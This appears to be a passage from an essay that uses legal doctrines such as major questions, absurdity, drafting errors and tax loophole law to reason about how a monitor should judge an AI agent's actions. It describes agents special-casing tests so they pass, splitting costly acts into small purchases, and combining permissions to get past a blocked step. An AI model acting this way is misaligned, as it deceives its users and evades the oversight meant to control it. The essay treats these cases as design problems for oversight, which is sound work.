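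Barrett gave an example in which only the quantity is unusual. A grocer who normally keeps 200 apples in the shop sends a clerk to the orchard to buy apples. Barrett thought the clerk had no authority to buy 1,000, according to the American broadcaster KRDO. "Buy apples" sets no limit, so the clerk has to infer one from how the shop usually works.

### What past practice can show

Past practice appears in nearly all of these arguments. Earlier trips would support the babysitter's case. The President's case was weaker because nobody had used the 1977 law to impose a tariff in almost fifty years. Earlier Presidents had often used that law for other purposes. When they wanted tariffs, they had used other laws, which makes the absence of tariffs under the 1977 law stronger evidence against the President.

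An overseer can use the same kind of evidence. If a team always asks a named colleague to approve changes to the live website, a request to "get the new page ready" probably doesn't include publishing it. If the user has often written "overwrite the shared copy" when they wanted that done, then "tidy this up" probably means something less drastic.

Past practice is better evidence of refusal than of consent. The earlier trips to the park count in the babysitter's favour only if the parents knew about them and didn't mind. If an agent has been deleting old records every Friday and nobody has noticed, that history is no evidence of what the user wants. A single occasion is weak evidence too. In 1971 President Nixon imposed a 10% tariff for a few months, and his lawyers later defended it under the 1977 law's predecessor, which had the same key words. Gorsuch thought that one episode, which the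 Supreme Court had never reviewed, proved very little. Anthropic's monitor gave a single occasion too much weight when it treated one earlier approval as general permission.

### A sliding rule for agents

Lord Camden's remark suggests a rule an overseer could apply. The harder an act is to reverse, or the further it is from what the user's team normally does, the more plainly the instruction must authorise it. People who want something drastic usually say so, and an overseer that wrongly allows an irreversible act can't correct the mistake.

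The rule works better as a demand for certainty than as a claim about language. Wurman had defended the major questions doctrine by arguing that people find the same text less clear when more depends on it. Tobia and colleagues tested this with a story about Bob, who has to decide whether his bank will be open on Saturday. When little depended on the answer, 95% of participants said Bob knew it would be open, and when a lot did, 86% said so. But the stakes made no difference to whether participants judged a notice about the opening hours to be clear, whether the notice was plain, ambiguous or vague. High stakes are a reason to check before relying on a text, even one that seems clear.

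To apply the rule to the request about the shop's website, suppose the team regularly adds servers on busy weekends and emails customers about late deliveries, but does none of the other things in the table.

| What the agent wants to do | Can anyone undo it? | Usual for this team? | Words that should be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add servers until Monday | Yes | Yes | The request as it stands |
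| Switch off product search to reduce the load | Yes | No | "Turn off anything customers can do without" |
| Email customers whose deliveries are late | No | Yes | "Let customers know if orders are delayed" |
| Delete last year's order records to free space | No | No | "Delete last year's orders" |
| Sign a one-year contract for servers | Not cheaply | No | "You can commit us for a year, up to $60,000" |

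The email is a difficult case for the rule as stated. The agent can't unsend an email, so reversibility alone would suggest requiring a very explicit instruction. But if the user has asked the agent to keep customers informed, sending email is how it does the job, and an overseer that required separate permission for each message would be useless. The rule should therefore exempt the ordinary steps of the task the user gave, even if they are irreversible. It would still apply if the agent decided on its own to email customers as a way to reduce traffic.

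An instruction can clearly authorise a drastic act without using the technical term for it. Gorsuch denied that his approach required Congress to use a magic word like "tariff", and said that "tax on imported goods" would have done just as well. A user who has never heard the term "force-push" can authorise one by telling the agent to replace the history on the server with the local copy. Claude Code's monitor similarly requires a message that describes the exact action, but it applies that requirement to everything its block rules cover. A sliding rule would accept a less specific instruction when the action is easy to undo.

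The rule works against users who want to give an agent broad authority. The man in *Attwood* granted about as broad a power as anyone could, and it still didn't cover the debts. A user who types "do whatever it takes" may mean it and be annoyed that the agent stopped at the order records. Kagan made a similar complaint in earlier cases, where she thought the Court had used the doctrine to cancel broad powers that Congress had deliberately granted.

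Barrett's clues can reduce this burden. If the user has told the agent that the order records are fully backed up and that the old ones are only taking up space, an overseer can reasonably allow the deletion even if the instruction was fairly loosely worded. The clue has to come from the user, though. A babysitter who finds tickets on the counter can be fairly sure who left them, but an agent that finds a note in a shared folder saying old orders are safe to delete can't, since a colleague may have written it about something else or an attacker may have planted it.

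### Who decides what is drastic?

If a rule depends on how drastic an act is, someone has to judge that, and the agent is the worst choice. It can describe its own act as routine, just as it can pick a convenient purpose, and it could split a large act into small ones that each look harmless.

Courts decide for themselves, case by case, what counts as "major", and have never set a figure. In the tariff case, Roberts cited the government's projections that the tariffs would cut the national deficit by $4 trillion and that related trade deals could be worth $15 trillion. He compared these with the $430 billion in the student debt case and nearly $50 billion in a case about evictions. All these sums are enormous, so they are little help in finding where the line is. Tobia and colleagues note that courts' judgements of what is "major" are commonly criticised as subjective.

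Overseeing software is easier in one respect than judging political significance, because an overseer can check facts such as whether a backup exists or whether a command affects only the user's own copy. It is harder to establish what is usual, because that varies between teams and can change with the amount. As with the apples and the liquor licence, adding two servers may be routine and adding two hundred may not be. A monitor can compare a request with the number of servers the team normally runs only if the team's standing notes include that number.

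A delegation envelope like Armesto and Kolb's can settle in advance whether an instruction covers an act, but only for acts the user thinks of. A parent, for example, wouldn't think to mention alligators. An overseer should therefore assume by default that a broad instruction doesn't cover acts that are both irreversible and unusual.

The default is hardest to follow in an emergency. Suppose a full disk takes down the website while the user is asleep, and deleting last year's orders is the quickest way to restore it. Under *Hawtayne*, the emergency gives the agent no extra authority. In the tariff case, the government argued that courts should read emergency laws generously, and Roberts rejected that argument. He quoted an earlier justice's warning that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies", and noted that dozens of emergencies declared under the 1977 law were still in force, the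 oldest more than forty years old.

The warning applies to an agent that can decide what counts as an emergency, since almost any blocked task can look urgent to whoever is trying to finish it. The strict answer will sometimes leave the shop offline overnight, but the agent can first try reversible options, such as moving the records to another disk or renting more space until morning.

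## When may the plain words be set aside or corrected?

Sometimes a user's words clearly cover an action that the user would hate. Suppose a user tells an agent to empty a temporary folder, not knowing that a colleague has left the only copy of a signed contract in it. The user typed what they meant to type but lacked a fact. Another user types "delete the files newer than 90 days" when they meant "older".

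Courts treat setting words aside and correcting them as separate problems. Under the absurdity doctrine, a court may depart from words the drafter chose deliberately if they would give a result no reasonable person could approve. A scrivener's error is a slip in writing the text down, and a court may correct it when the intended wording is obvious. Lawyers sometimes conflate the two because an absurd result is often the best evidence of a slip. But a court can correct a slip by restoring the intended wording, and no such wording exists if the drafter never thought of the situation.

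### Results nobody could have wanted

A law of Bologna ordered the severest punishment for anyone who drew blood in the streets. When a man fell down in the street in a fit, a surgeon opened one of his veins, which doctors then regarded as treatment. The words covered what the surgeon did, but the accepted ruling was that the law did not apply to him.

The U.S. Supreme Court retold the story in *United States v. Kirby* (1868). Kirby, a Kentucky sheriff, had boarded a steamboat to arrest a man on two murder charges. The man was carrying the mail, and federal prosecutors charged Kirby under a law that fined anyone who "knowingly and wilfully" obstructed the mail or its carrier. The Court ruled for Kirby. It wrote that courts should limit general terms so that they don't lead to "injustice, oppression, or an absurd consequence", and should presume that the legislature intended the necessary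 exceptions. It also cited an old English ruling that a law making it a felony to break out of prison did not apply to a prisoner who fled a fire, because he should not be hanged for saving his own life.

The exception in *Kirby* was narrow. Mail carriers remained exempt from arrest in civil disputes, so a sheriff enforcing a debt could not have used the exception. The Court also had some support in the words "knowingly and wilfully", which it read as excluding people who delay the mail only as an unavoidable effect of a lawful act. Levin, Segal and Stanford (2019) distinguish between using absurdity to choose among possible meanings and using it to nullify the text, and *Kirby* arguably does some of both.

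*Green v. Bock Laundry* shows that a court can recognise an absurdity and still not know how to fix it. Paul Green, a prisoner on work release at a car wash, lost an arm in a dryer. He sued the manufacturer, whose lawyers told the jury about his burglary convictions, and he lost the case. A federal rule let judges exclude evidence of a witness's past felonies unless its value outweighed its prejudicial effect "to the defendant". That wording makes sense in a criminal trial, but in Green's civil suit it protected the manufacturer and not him.

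In *Green v. Bock Laundry Machine Co.* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court agreed with a lower court that, for civil trials, the rule "can't mean what it says". But "defendant" could stand for any witness, any party who calls a witness, or only the accused in a criminal trial. After a long study of the rule's legislative history, the Court chose the last reading. Green still lost, because under that reading neither side in a civil case gets the protection. An overseer can likewise be sure that the literal meaning of an instruction is not what the user intended, without knowing what the user would have wanted instead.

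Blackman (2011), in *When is a statute absurd?*, quotes an article that treats a rule like the one in *Green* as absurd on its face, in virtually every case of its kind. The law in *Kirby* usually worked well and gave an absurd result only when a carrier was wanted for murder. Most absurd instructions to agents are probably like the law in *Kirby*. For example, a request to empty the temporary folder is sensible unless the contract is in it.

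### The deadline in *Locke*

The Court was much stricter in *United States v. Locke* (1985). The Lockes' business dug gravel in Nevada on ten mining claims worth several million dollars. A 1976 Act required them to file a notice every year "prior to December 31" or lose the claims. They filed on 31 December 1980. According to Justice Lewis Powell's dissent, they had sent their daughter to ask a government office about the deadline, and staff told her "on or before December 31". An official 1978 pamphlet contained the same mistake. The Court held that the family had filed a day late, though it left open whether the bad advice gave them a separate defence.

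A drafter who wants a deadline at the end of the year would normally include the last day, so this one may well have made a mistake. The majority answered that a deadline's purpose can't show that its date is wrong, because nearly any other date would serve that purpose equally well. The government's regulations also gave 30 December as the last day. In dissent, Justice John Paul Stevens pointed to another drafting error in the same section and added that the government itself didn't follow the section literally, since it accepted mailed notices that arrived as late as 19 January.

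Numbers in an instruction are usually like the date in *Locke*. If a user tells an agent to keep the last 30 log files, 28 or 35 would have worked about as well, so the purpose gives an overseer no reason to think that 30 is wrong. A reversed direction is easier to detect, because an instruction to delete the newest files when the user meant the oldest would defeat its own purpose.

### Should courts have this power at all?

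Scalia and Garner accept the absurdity doctrine on two conditions, which Rappaport quotes in *Mike Ramsey on Scalia and the Absurdity Rule*. First, no reasonable person could have intended the result. Second, the court can fix the result by changing or adding a particular word or phrase whose inclusion or omission was an obvious technical error. Scalia and Garner exclude cases where the drafter failed to foresee what a provision would do.

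The second condition makes the absurdity doctrine close to a rule about drafting slips. The lawmakers of Bologna hadn't thought of surgeons, which is different from leaving out a word by accident, so a judge who followed Scalia and Garner would have to find the surgeon some other defence. Rappaport objects that he knows of no source from the early United States for the second condition, though the first resembles a rule that Chief Justice John Marshall stated in that period.

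Manning (2003), in *The Absurdity Doctrine*, goes further and would largely abandon the doctrine. The doctrine assumes that if a result offends widely shared values, the legislature didn't foresee it and would have avoided it. Manning replies that even an odd phrase may be part of the compromise that got the law passed. He also rejects the argument that courts may fix absurd laws whatever the legislature wanted. Judges reviewing a law under the Constitution strike it down as irrational only in extreme cases, and he sees no reason why they should be freer to override it when they interpret it.

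Staszewski (2006), in *Avoiding Absurdity*, replies that the doctrine protects the constitutional values of fairness and equal treatment, and does so more gently than striking laws down. He adds that the milder methods Manning recommends bring the same values back into interpretation. Huang's *Rationalizing Absurdity* similarly treats the doctrine as a weak form of the practice of reading laws to avoid constitutional problems. *Green* fits this account fairly well, because the Court stressed that both sides in a civil case have an equal right to a fair procedure. The surgeon's case fits less well, unless one thinks punishing him would also have been unconstitutional.

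Most of this argument is about the balance between courts and legislatures, and that part matters little for an agent. But a single user's strange instruction may also have a reason the reader can't see. A user who says "don't restart the old server, even if it's slow" may know that the server won't come back up.

### Correcting a slip

The leading English case on slips is *Inco Europe Ltd and Others v. First Choice Distribution* (2000), decided by the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court. The owners of a lost cargo of nickel had sued several firms in England. One firm asked the judge to halt the case because the parties had agreed to arbitrate in the Netherlands. The judge refused, and the firm wanted to appeal.

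In one case, an Act of 1996 appeared to forbid the appeal. Its drafter had updated an older provision about limits on appeals, and the new wording, read literally, abolished appeals under every section that didn't mention them. Lord Nicholls was sure this was an accident, because the change appeared in a list of merely "consequential" amendments, the Act restricted appeals expressly elsewhere, and years of official reports on the bill contained no suggestion of taking this right away. The court therefore read extra words into the provision so that it permitted the appeal.

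Lord Nicholls said that a court must be "abundantly sure" of three things before it adds, removes or replaces words:

1. what the provision was meant to do;
2. that the drafter and Parliament failed, by inadvertence, to do it;
3. the substance of what Parliament would have enacted if somebody had noticed the error, though not necessarily the exact words.

He called the third crucial, because without it a judge would be making law rather than interpreting it. He added that even a court sure of all three might decline to make the correction, because it may depart too far from the text or because the subject may call for strict reading, as criminal law does.

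English courts treat private documents in much the same way. The test in *Chartbrook*, a dispute over a property contract, is whether it would be clear to a reasonable person with the parties' background knowledge both that there was a mistake and what would cure it (reported by the law publisher ICLR, 2009). A user's request is closer to a contract than to an Act of Parliament, so the contract test may suit an overseer better.

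A lease described in Maitland Chambers' *Littman & Anor v Aspen Oil (Broking) Ltd* (2005) shows why the third requirement concerns substance. The lease let the tenant end it early, subject to a condition that applied to "a notice given by the landlord". This made no sense, and the landlord argued that the phrase should have read either "given by the tenant" or "given to the landlord". Both corrections give the condition the same effect, so the judge didn't need to know which word was wrong. On appeal the tenant sensibly proposed a different mistake, whose correction would have given the condition a different effect.

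### When "less" became "more"

American courts had to interpret a reversed comparison in the Class Action Fairness Act of 2005. The Act let parties appeal certain rulings about which court should hear a case if they applied "not less than 7 days after entry of the order". Read literally, this makes them wait a week and then sets no deadline. All the other evidence, including a 60-day limit on the appeal court's own decision, suggested that Congress wanted quick appeals.

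A transport workers' union filed a notice six days after such a ruling and a proper application 43 days after it. In *Amalgamated Transit Union Local 1309 v. Laidlaw Transit Services, Inc* (2006), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, read "less" as "more", which made the application late. The judges admitted they were "somewhat troubled" at replacing a word that Congress had passed with its opposite. They thought it would be unfair to apply the new reading to a union that had relied on the text, so they treated its two filings together as one application made in time.

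Six judges dissented when the Ninth Circuit refused to rehear the case. Judge Jay Bybee argued that the sentence was grammatical and clear, so nobody could call it a clerical error just because another word would have been more logical. He also argued that it was not absurd, since other statutes impose waiting periods with no end date. The Senate report that the court relied on was dated ten days after the President signed the bill. Bybee also asked what other words Congress could have used if it had wanted a waiting period.

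Easterbrook refused to make the correction in *Spivey v. Vertrue* (2008). According to a lawyer's account (Costello, 2008), five other federal appeals courts had made it. They worried that without it there would be no deadline for an appeal. Easterbrook found that a general rule of procedure already sets a 30-day limit whenever a statute gives none. Parties could therefore appeal from day 7 to day 30, which is odd but workable.

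In 2009 the U.S. Congress replaced the phrase with "not more than 10 days", in an Act that also lengthened several other short deadlines. The five courts had probably been right about what Congress wanted. But the literal reading wasn't absurd, as Easterbrook found by checking the surrounding rules before deciding whether the text needed repair.

Costello also passes on a warning from the legal blogger Howard Bashman that when a court corrects a statute, rather than Congress, the old words stay in the text and mislead the next reader. An agent creates the same problem if it follows the sensible version of a faulty cleanup rule without telling anyone. The faulty rule stays in the file, and the next agent may follow it literally, so the first agent should at least report the error.

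### How sure is sure enough?

Scalia said in a 1994 case that a judge may correct a drafting error only when the intended meaning is "absolutely clear", according to Law & Liberty's *Overcoming Objections to Honest Originalism*. Doerfler (2016), in *The Scrivener's Error*, argues that this is much too strict. A court misreads a statute when it enforces a real mistake, just as it does when it corrects one that wasn't there. The usual test guards only against false positives, so courts will systematically miss real errors. Stein (2023) would have judges work out the probability of each plausible meaning and adopt the most likely one, without requiring any special level of certainty.

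Siegel (2001), in *What Statutory Drafting Errors Teach Us About Statutory Interpretation*, focuses more on how to spot a drafting mistake than on how sure to be of one. His example is a law that lets a plaintiff sue in a district "where any defendant resides, if all defendants reside in the same state". Suppose two companies both reside in Ohio and one of them also resides in Texas. The words allow a suit in Texas, although the drafters surely meant to allow one only in Ohio. Siegel looks for a startling clash between the text and the background principles of that area of law, here the principle that trials should take place somewhere convenient.

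*King v. Burwell* (2015) is a much harder case. The Affordable Care Act gave people tax credits for health insurance bought through "an Exchange established by the State". In 34 states the federal government had set up the exchange because the state had not. Opponents of the Act argued that people in those states should get no credits, a result that could have wrecked the insurance markets there. The Supreme Court ruled against them six to three. The majority held that the phrase was ambiguous in context and could include federal exchanges, and did not say that it was correcting a slip.

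Scalia dissented. He thought Congress might have limited the credits on purpose, to encourage states to set up their own exchanges, and that any mistake was in the law's design, not its transcription. Doerfler agrees that the majority's reading of the words was implausible, but thinks the phrase was probably a drafting error and the doctrine should have let the Court say so. The first requirement of the *Inco* test seems to be met, since the Act aimed to make insurance affordable everywhere. The third is also fairly easy to meet, because adding "or by the federal government" would fix the phrase. The second is harder, because if there was a real chance that the limit was deliberate, a court that removed it might have been rewriting the law.

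In *High-Stakes Interpretation*, Doerfler observes that courts tend to find a text less clear when a lot depends on it, which frees them to avoid a bad outcome. This may have happened in *King*. A monitor that did the same could treat a clear instruction as ambiguous whenever the literal reading conflicted with something important.

### A deletion rule with its sign reversed

Suppose a company backs up its database every night and has a year's worth of backups. A user tells an agent, "Each night, delete backups where age < 90 days, so we always have the last three months." The user almost certainly meant ">". As typed, the rule would delete the last three months of backups and keep everything older. It would also delete each new backup the night after it was made.

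| Backups | Rule as typed | Rule with the sign reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The 90 newest (0 to 89 days old) | Delete | Keep |
| The one that is exactly 90 days old | Keep | Delete if the user meant "≥", keep if ">" |
| The 274 oldest (91 to 364 days old) | Keep | Delete |

This instruction clearly passes the *Inco* test. The user stated the purpose in the same sentence, and the rule destroys what the user wanted to protect, so the error must be an accident. The substance of the right rule is also clear. The user may have mistyped the symbol or written "delete" for "keep", but as with the two corrections to the lease, correcting either mistake gives the same result for every backup except the one on the boundary. The agent should leave that one alone, because it's unclear from the message whether to delete it.

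If the user states no purpose and makes only the single request "Delete backups where age < 90 days," a slip is still likely, because people who clear out backups usually remove the old ones. Siegel would count that as a background principle. But the user may have discovered that malicious software got into the database 90 days ago and has been in every backup since, in which case the words are right. Bybee's question applies here too, since a user who wanted to delete the recent backups would word the request this way. An overseer should also check the surrounding circumstances first, as Easterbrook did. Another program may already copy the recent backups to a second site, which would make the literal instruction odd but harmless.

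The choice depends on the cost of each mistake as well as on the odds. Let q be the probability that the user wants a particular deletion. Let L be the loss if the agent makes a deletion the user didn't want, and D the loss from holding back one that the user did want. Allowing the deletion is better on average only if qD is greater than (1 − q)L, which is the same as

q > L / (L + D)

If the two losses are equal, the threshold is one half, and the overseer should follow the more probable reading, as Stein recommends. A court is in roughly this position when it has to choose between two readings and either mistake would misapply the law. But losing backups might be a thousand times worse than paying to store them for another day, which would put the threshold at about 99.9%.

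If there is a 95% chance that the user reversed the sign, there is a 95% chance that they want the oldest backups deleted and a 5% chance that they want the newest deleted. Neither probability is high enough to justify a deletion, so the agent should delete nothing until it hears from the user. A court has to apply one of the readings, while an agent can wait, so Doerfler's objection to strict tests has less force for an agent than for a judge. If the message states the purpose, the probability that the user wants the oldest backups deleted may well rise above 99.9%. An overseer could then reasonably allow that deletion, though Claude Code's monitor, which looks for a message describing the exact action, might still block it.

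### Holding back and going further

The arithmetic suggests that an agent should hold back from something the words allow if it has even a modest suspicion that the user didn't mean to allow it. The agent should be nearly certain of what the user meant before doing something the words don't allow. It should clearly leave the contract in the temporary folder alone, even though Scalia and Garner's second condition would rule out an exception because the user made no clerical error. That condition exists to stop judges rewriting laws, and leaving one file in place barely changes the user's instruction.

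The best-known uses of the absurdity doctrine seem to count against the view that an agent should hardly ever use it to permit a forbidden act. The surgeon, the sheriff and the prisoner had all done something the words of the law forbade, and in each case the court let them off. In *Holy Trinity*, the court likewise gave the church more freedom by narrowing the words of a ban.

Part of the answer is that those courts were deciding whether to punish somebody after the event. Without an exception, the surgeon would have been punished for helping a sick man. A monitor usually decides before the agent acts, and a refusal does the agent no harm. The sheriff also had a court's warrant, so he wasn't relying on absurdity alone to justify the arrest. An agent that ignores a ban because it seems silly has no comparable authority.

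American law does give this kind of latitude to some bodies that act for others. In *Avoiding Absurdity?*, Sunstein (2002) describes and welcomes a line of cases that let government agencies depart from a statute's literal words to prevent absurd or patently unreasonable outcomes. An agency resembles an AI agent more than a court does, because it acts on instructions someone else wrote. But it is also a public body that courts can review, and it usually has time to explain itself before much harm is done.

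There are still cases where an agent should do what the words forbid. Suppose a user says, "Import the supplier's new price list tonight, and don't stop the import once it's running." The last import took hours, and somebody interrupted it. Halfway through, the agent sees that a fault in the supplier's file is setting every price in the shop to zero. Customers have begun to order, and the user is asleep. Stopping the import breaks an express instruction, but the user can run it again in the morning, whereas letting it finish could mean thousands of orders at no charge. No reasonable user would want the agent to carry on, just as the prison law did not require the prisoner to stay in the burning prison.

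So the lopsided rule needs a small correction: it should depend on what the user can undo, as well as on whether the words permit or forbid an act. The agent may stop the import because the user can still decide what happens next. Absurdity doesn't also justify cancelling the orders or writing to the customers. The sheriff in *Kirby* likewise claimed to have used only as much force as the arrest needed.

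The case is harder when the forbidden act can't be undone either. Suppose a user has told the agent never to copy customer records off a certain server, and the server's disk begins to fail in the middle of the night. The agent could save the records by copying them to another machine. Most users would probably be glad, but some companies ban such copies because of a privacy law or a promise to a client, which the company would break as soon as the records left the server. The ban has a plausible purpose even when the disk is failing, so following it isn't absurd, and the overseer should block the copy even though the records may be gone by morning.

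## What if an action fits the words but defeats their point?

Suppose a user asks an agent to get a program's tests to pass, and the agent writes code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. The tests pass, but the program is as broken as before. The agent has found a loophole, a way of meeting the words of a request while defeating its point. The request contains no mistake in its wording for an overseer to correct. Tax law has the most developed legal tests for loopholes, probably because a clever reading of a tax statute can be worth a lot of money.

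### A company that lasted six days

Evelyn Gregory owned all of United Mortgage Corporation, which held 1,000 shares in a company called Monitor. In 1928 those shares could fetch a large profit. If United sold them, it would pay tax on the gain, and Gregory would pay a further tax when United passed the money to her as a dividend. But shareholders paid no tax on shares they received in a "reorganization". The statute defined this as a transfer of all or part of a company's assets to another company, which the first company or its shareholders then controlled. Gregory went through these steps:

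1. On 18 September she set up a new company, Averill.
2. Three days later United transferred the Monitor shares to Averill, and Averill issued all its own shares to her.
3. On 24 September she dissolved Averill and received the Monitor shares.
4. She immediately sold them for $133,333.33, and reported only a capital gain of $76,007.88.

Averill never did any other business, and nobody disputed that the point was to save tax. The tax authorities taxed Gregory as if United had paid her a dividend. The Board of Tax Appeals sided with her, because every step had really happened and a very detailed statute leaves little room for reading things into it.

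A federal appeals court reversed the Board. In *Helvering v. Gregory* (1934), Learned Hand accepted that a wish to avoid tax doesn't spoil an arrangement the law allows, and wrote that "there is not even a patriotic duty to increase one's taxes". He also accepted that the steps had happened. But he thought a sentence could mean more than its separate words, "as a melody is more than the notes". Congress had exempted reorganisations so that businesses could rearrange their holdings, and had assumed they would do so for business reasons. It had not meant to exempt passing shares through a short-lived company to their owner.

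In *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), the U.S. Supreme Court agreed and tied the result more closely to the text. The exemption covered shares distributed "in pursuance of a plan of reorganization", which the Court took to mean a plan to reorganise a business. A textualist could perhaps accept that reading, but the statute's definition of "reorganization" mentioned no business reason, so the courts needed the statute's purpose to reach their answer.

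Both courts set Gregory's motive aside and asked whether she had done what the statute described. An overseer can likewise ask whether an agent did what its task described, without having to show that the agent meant to cheat, which would be very hard to establish for a language model.

### The tests that followed

American courts developed *Gregory* into the economic substance doctrine, which the U.S. Congress added to the tax code as section 7701(o) through the *Health Care and Education Reconciliation Act of 2010*. Preng, Webber and Vasquez's *Economic Substance Has Drawn Renewed IRS Attention* explains that, where the doctrine is relevant, a transaction must meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position apart from its effect on federal income tax, and the taxpayer must also have a substantial purpose for it apart from that tax. A taxpayer whose transaction fails either requirement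 owes a penalty of 20% of the underpaid tax, or 40% if they didn't disclose the transaction, according to Tax Controversy 360's *IRS Changes Position on Approval for Assertion of Codified Economic Substance Doctrine* (2022). The penalty applies even if the taxpayer acted in good faith.

Britain chose a more forgiving test. Its general anti-abuse rule, in the *Finance Act 2013*, covers arrangements with a tax advantage as a main purpose, but only if they are "abusive", meaning that nobody could reasonably think them a reasonable way to act, given the tax provisions involved. Under this double reasonableness test, a judge who thinks an arrangement unreasonable may still have to let it stand, because someone else could reasonably disagree. The tax authority, HMRC, has to prove the abuse, as Pinsent Masons notes in *The UK's general anti-abuse rule*.

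The words about the tax provisions matter. In the government's 2012 draft, which Hatjantonas (2012) examined, the corresponding clause referred only to a reasonable course of action in all the circumstances. Gregory's plan was a reasonable way to keep more of her money, but a much less reasonable use of a rule about reorganising businesses. An overseer should likewise ask whether an action is a reasonable response to the request, not just whether it was a sensible way for the agent to finish.

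### Three parcels

A shop should charge £3 for delivery plus £1 per kilogram, but a bug makes it charge a flat £3 for every parcel. The tests check parcels of 1, 5 and 12 kilograms. A user tells an agent to "get the delivery tests to pass", and the agent adds three lines that return £4, £8 and £15 for exactly those weights, a practice programmers call special-casing.

| Parcel | In the tests? | Correct price | Price after special-casing | Price after a real repair |
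|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kg | Yes | £4 | £4 | £4 |
| 3 kg | No | £6 | £3 | £6 |
| 5 kg | Yes | £8 | £8 | £8 |
| 8 kg | No | £11 | £3 | £11 |
| 12 kg | Yes | £15 | £15 | £15 |

Under the first part of the American test, an overseer would ask whether the new code changes the shop in a meaningful way, apart from its effect on the tests. A customer with a 5-kilogram parcel now pays the right price, so the change has some real effect. But almost every other weight still gets the wrong price. The overseer can discover this by trying a few weights that the tests leave out, without knowing the agent's reasons.

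Under the second limb, the agent needs a substantial reason for the three lines apart from passing the tests. It has none, because the tests are the only reason to pick 1, 5 and 12. This limb helps the overseer recognise legitimate special cases. If the shop had a promotional price for its own 5-kilogram gift box, the code for that price would also apply to a single weight, but the price list would supply a reason. The overseer should look for that reason in the price list or the request, because the agent can always invent one.

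The British test gives the same answer here, since hardly anyone could defend the three lines as a way to fix delivery charges. The two tests differ on closer cases. Suppose a software test fails because the testing machine is slow and the shop has only two seconds to respond, so the agent raises the limit to five. Nothing changes for customers, so a strict overseer could say the edit fails the first limb. But plenty of programmers would call it a sensible repair, so it would pass the British test.

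For edits that a user can easily undo, the British test seems better, provided the agent reports what it did. American law sets a higher penalty for undisclosed transactions, which suggests a similar policy for agents. If the agent says that it hard-coded three prices, the user can ask for a proper repair. Otherwise, the user may see only passing tests and put the shop online.

Sometimes the user wants the shortcut and says so, for instance because they need the three prices for a demonstration tonight. Section 7701(o) applies only where the doctrine "is relevant", and lawyers still dispute when it is. In a court brief, the Taxpayers Protection Alliance (2026), an advocacy group, argued that the doctrine is not relevant when a taxpayer chooses among options the tax code otherwise allows. An overseer needs a threshold like this. If a user wants a page to load faster, the agent can compress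 the images or remove an unused script, and it shouldn't need a deeper purpose for picking the easier one.

### Whose affairs are they?

Hand's remark about patriotic duty reflects the principle that people may arrange their affairs to pay as little tax as the law allows. British lawyers associate this principle with a 1930s case about the Duke of Westminster. He had replaced much of his gardener's wages with payments under a formal deed, and the House of Lords let him deduct those payments from his taxable income.

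An AI agent should not have a taxpayer's freedom to do whatever fits the words. Taxpayers have this freedom because the money is theirs and the government is taking some of it, and because they need to plan. The Senate Finance Committee's *Economic Substance Doctrine* notes that taxpayers may generally rely on the detailed rules when they arrange transactions, although courts sometimes deny them a benefit that the literal terms allow. A software agent has no money at stake and no affairs of its own to arrange. Agency law also requires a human agent to act loyally for the principal's benefit, so the agent may not exploit gaps in the principal's instructions.

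An agent may still be free to use loopholes in other people's rules. A tax adviser can look for gaps in the tax code on a client's behalf, but not in the client's own instructions. If a user wants the cheapest train journey, and two tickets split at a station along the way cost less than a single ticket, loyalty to the user is a reason to buy the two tickets, as long as the railway permits it.

Judging an action is harder when the agent has two principals. Suppose a company bans customer records "on laptops", and an employee asks the company's agent to put them on a tablet. The employee may welcome the loophole, but the agent also works for the company, and a tablet is as easy to lose as a laptop, so the overseer should block the copy.

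### One large act in small pieces

Each of Gregory's steps was ordinary, since people often set up companies, transfer shares and dissolve companies. The problem became clear only when the courts considered the steps together. The Supreme Court described them as carrying out a "preconceived plan" to get a parcel of shares to their owner.

The House of Lords took a similar approach in 1981, in a case about a farming company called Ramsay. To avoid tax on a gain, the company had bought a ready-made scheme that produced a loss on paper and a matching gain that was supposed to be tax-free. The Lords held that a court could consider a planned series of steps as a whole.

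Government agencies can divide their actions too. In *Major Questions Avoidance and Anti-Avoidance*, Hemel (2025) describes how they might escape the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorisation. One tactic, which he calls slicing, is to split a big rule into several small ones under the same statute. During the Covid pandemic, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention banned evictions through a series of orders, each lasting one to four months. The Supreme Court did not strike down the ban until the fifth order. An agency could also slice by region, or issue 26 identical rules for 26 industries.

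An overseer that judges one action at a time has the same weakness. Suppose a user lets an agent spend up to $500 without asking, and the agent buys ten servers at $450 each. Every purchase is within the limit, but together they cost $4,500. The agent may have planned this, or it may have just added a server whenever the website slowed down. Either way, the user would probably want to know long before the tenth purchase.

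American environmental law, as Hemel mentions in passing, forbids an agency to divide a plan into parts so that each part seems to do little harm. An overseer could apply the same rule to an AI agent by keeping running totals of how much it has spent, how many records it has deleted and how many people it has emailed, and judging each new action together with the earlier ones.

Checking totals won't reveal what Hemel calls lumping, in which an agency combines powers from different statutes. After losing the student debt case, the Biden administration used other laws to cancel $167 billion of debt for 4.75 million borrowers within eleven months. An agent could combine its permissions in a similar way. If it is barred from giving a contractor access to the customer database, it could export the data as a report, save the report in a shared folder and invite the contractor to the folder. No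 single total would look unusual, so the overseer has to compare the result with what the user ruled out.

But a second attempt by a different route isn't always evasion. Hemel points out that no clear line separates avoiding the doctrine from accepting a smaller rule, and he thinks people will disagree about whether avoidance is bad. Claude Code's monitor directs a blocked agent to look for a safer route. The overseer should check whether the new route removes the reason for the block. A report with only monthly totals removes it, because the contractor never sees a customer's name.

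### When people use loopholes, and when models do

For *Loopholes, a Window into Value Alignment and the Learning of Meaning*, Bridgers, Schulz and Ullman (2021) surveyed 260 American parents about 425 children. The parents reported that 60% of the children used loopholes or had used them in the past. One child, whose parent had said "you need to do some reading", read a sentence. Loophole use typically began at five or six, peaked at seven or eight and faded at nine or ten.

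Bridgers and colleagues also asked 55 adults to judge stories in which a child obeyed a parent, disobeyed or found a loophole. On a scale from 0 to 3, the adults expected a loophole to cause about 0.65 points less trouble than open disobedience, and thought the parent would find it 0.77 points funnier. Twenty children in a pilot also expected a loophole to cause less trouble. A larger project, *Learning Loopholes*, had 733 participants across four studies and found the same expectation among children aged four to ten.

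This leniency is a poor guide for an overseer. A loophole can be funny when it leaves a toy on the bed, but not when it loses a database. The leniency also seems to fade when more is at stake, since Parece, Bridgers and colleagues (2023) found in *Skirting the Sacred* that moral violations make intentional misunderstandings worse.

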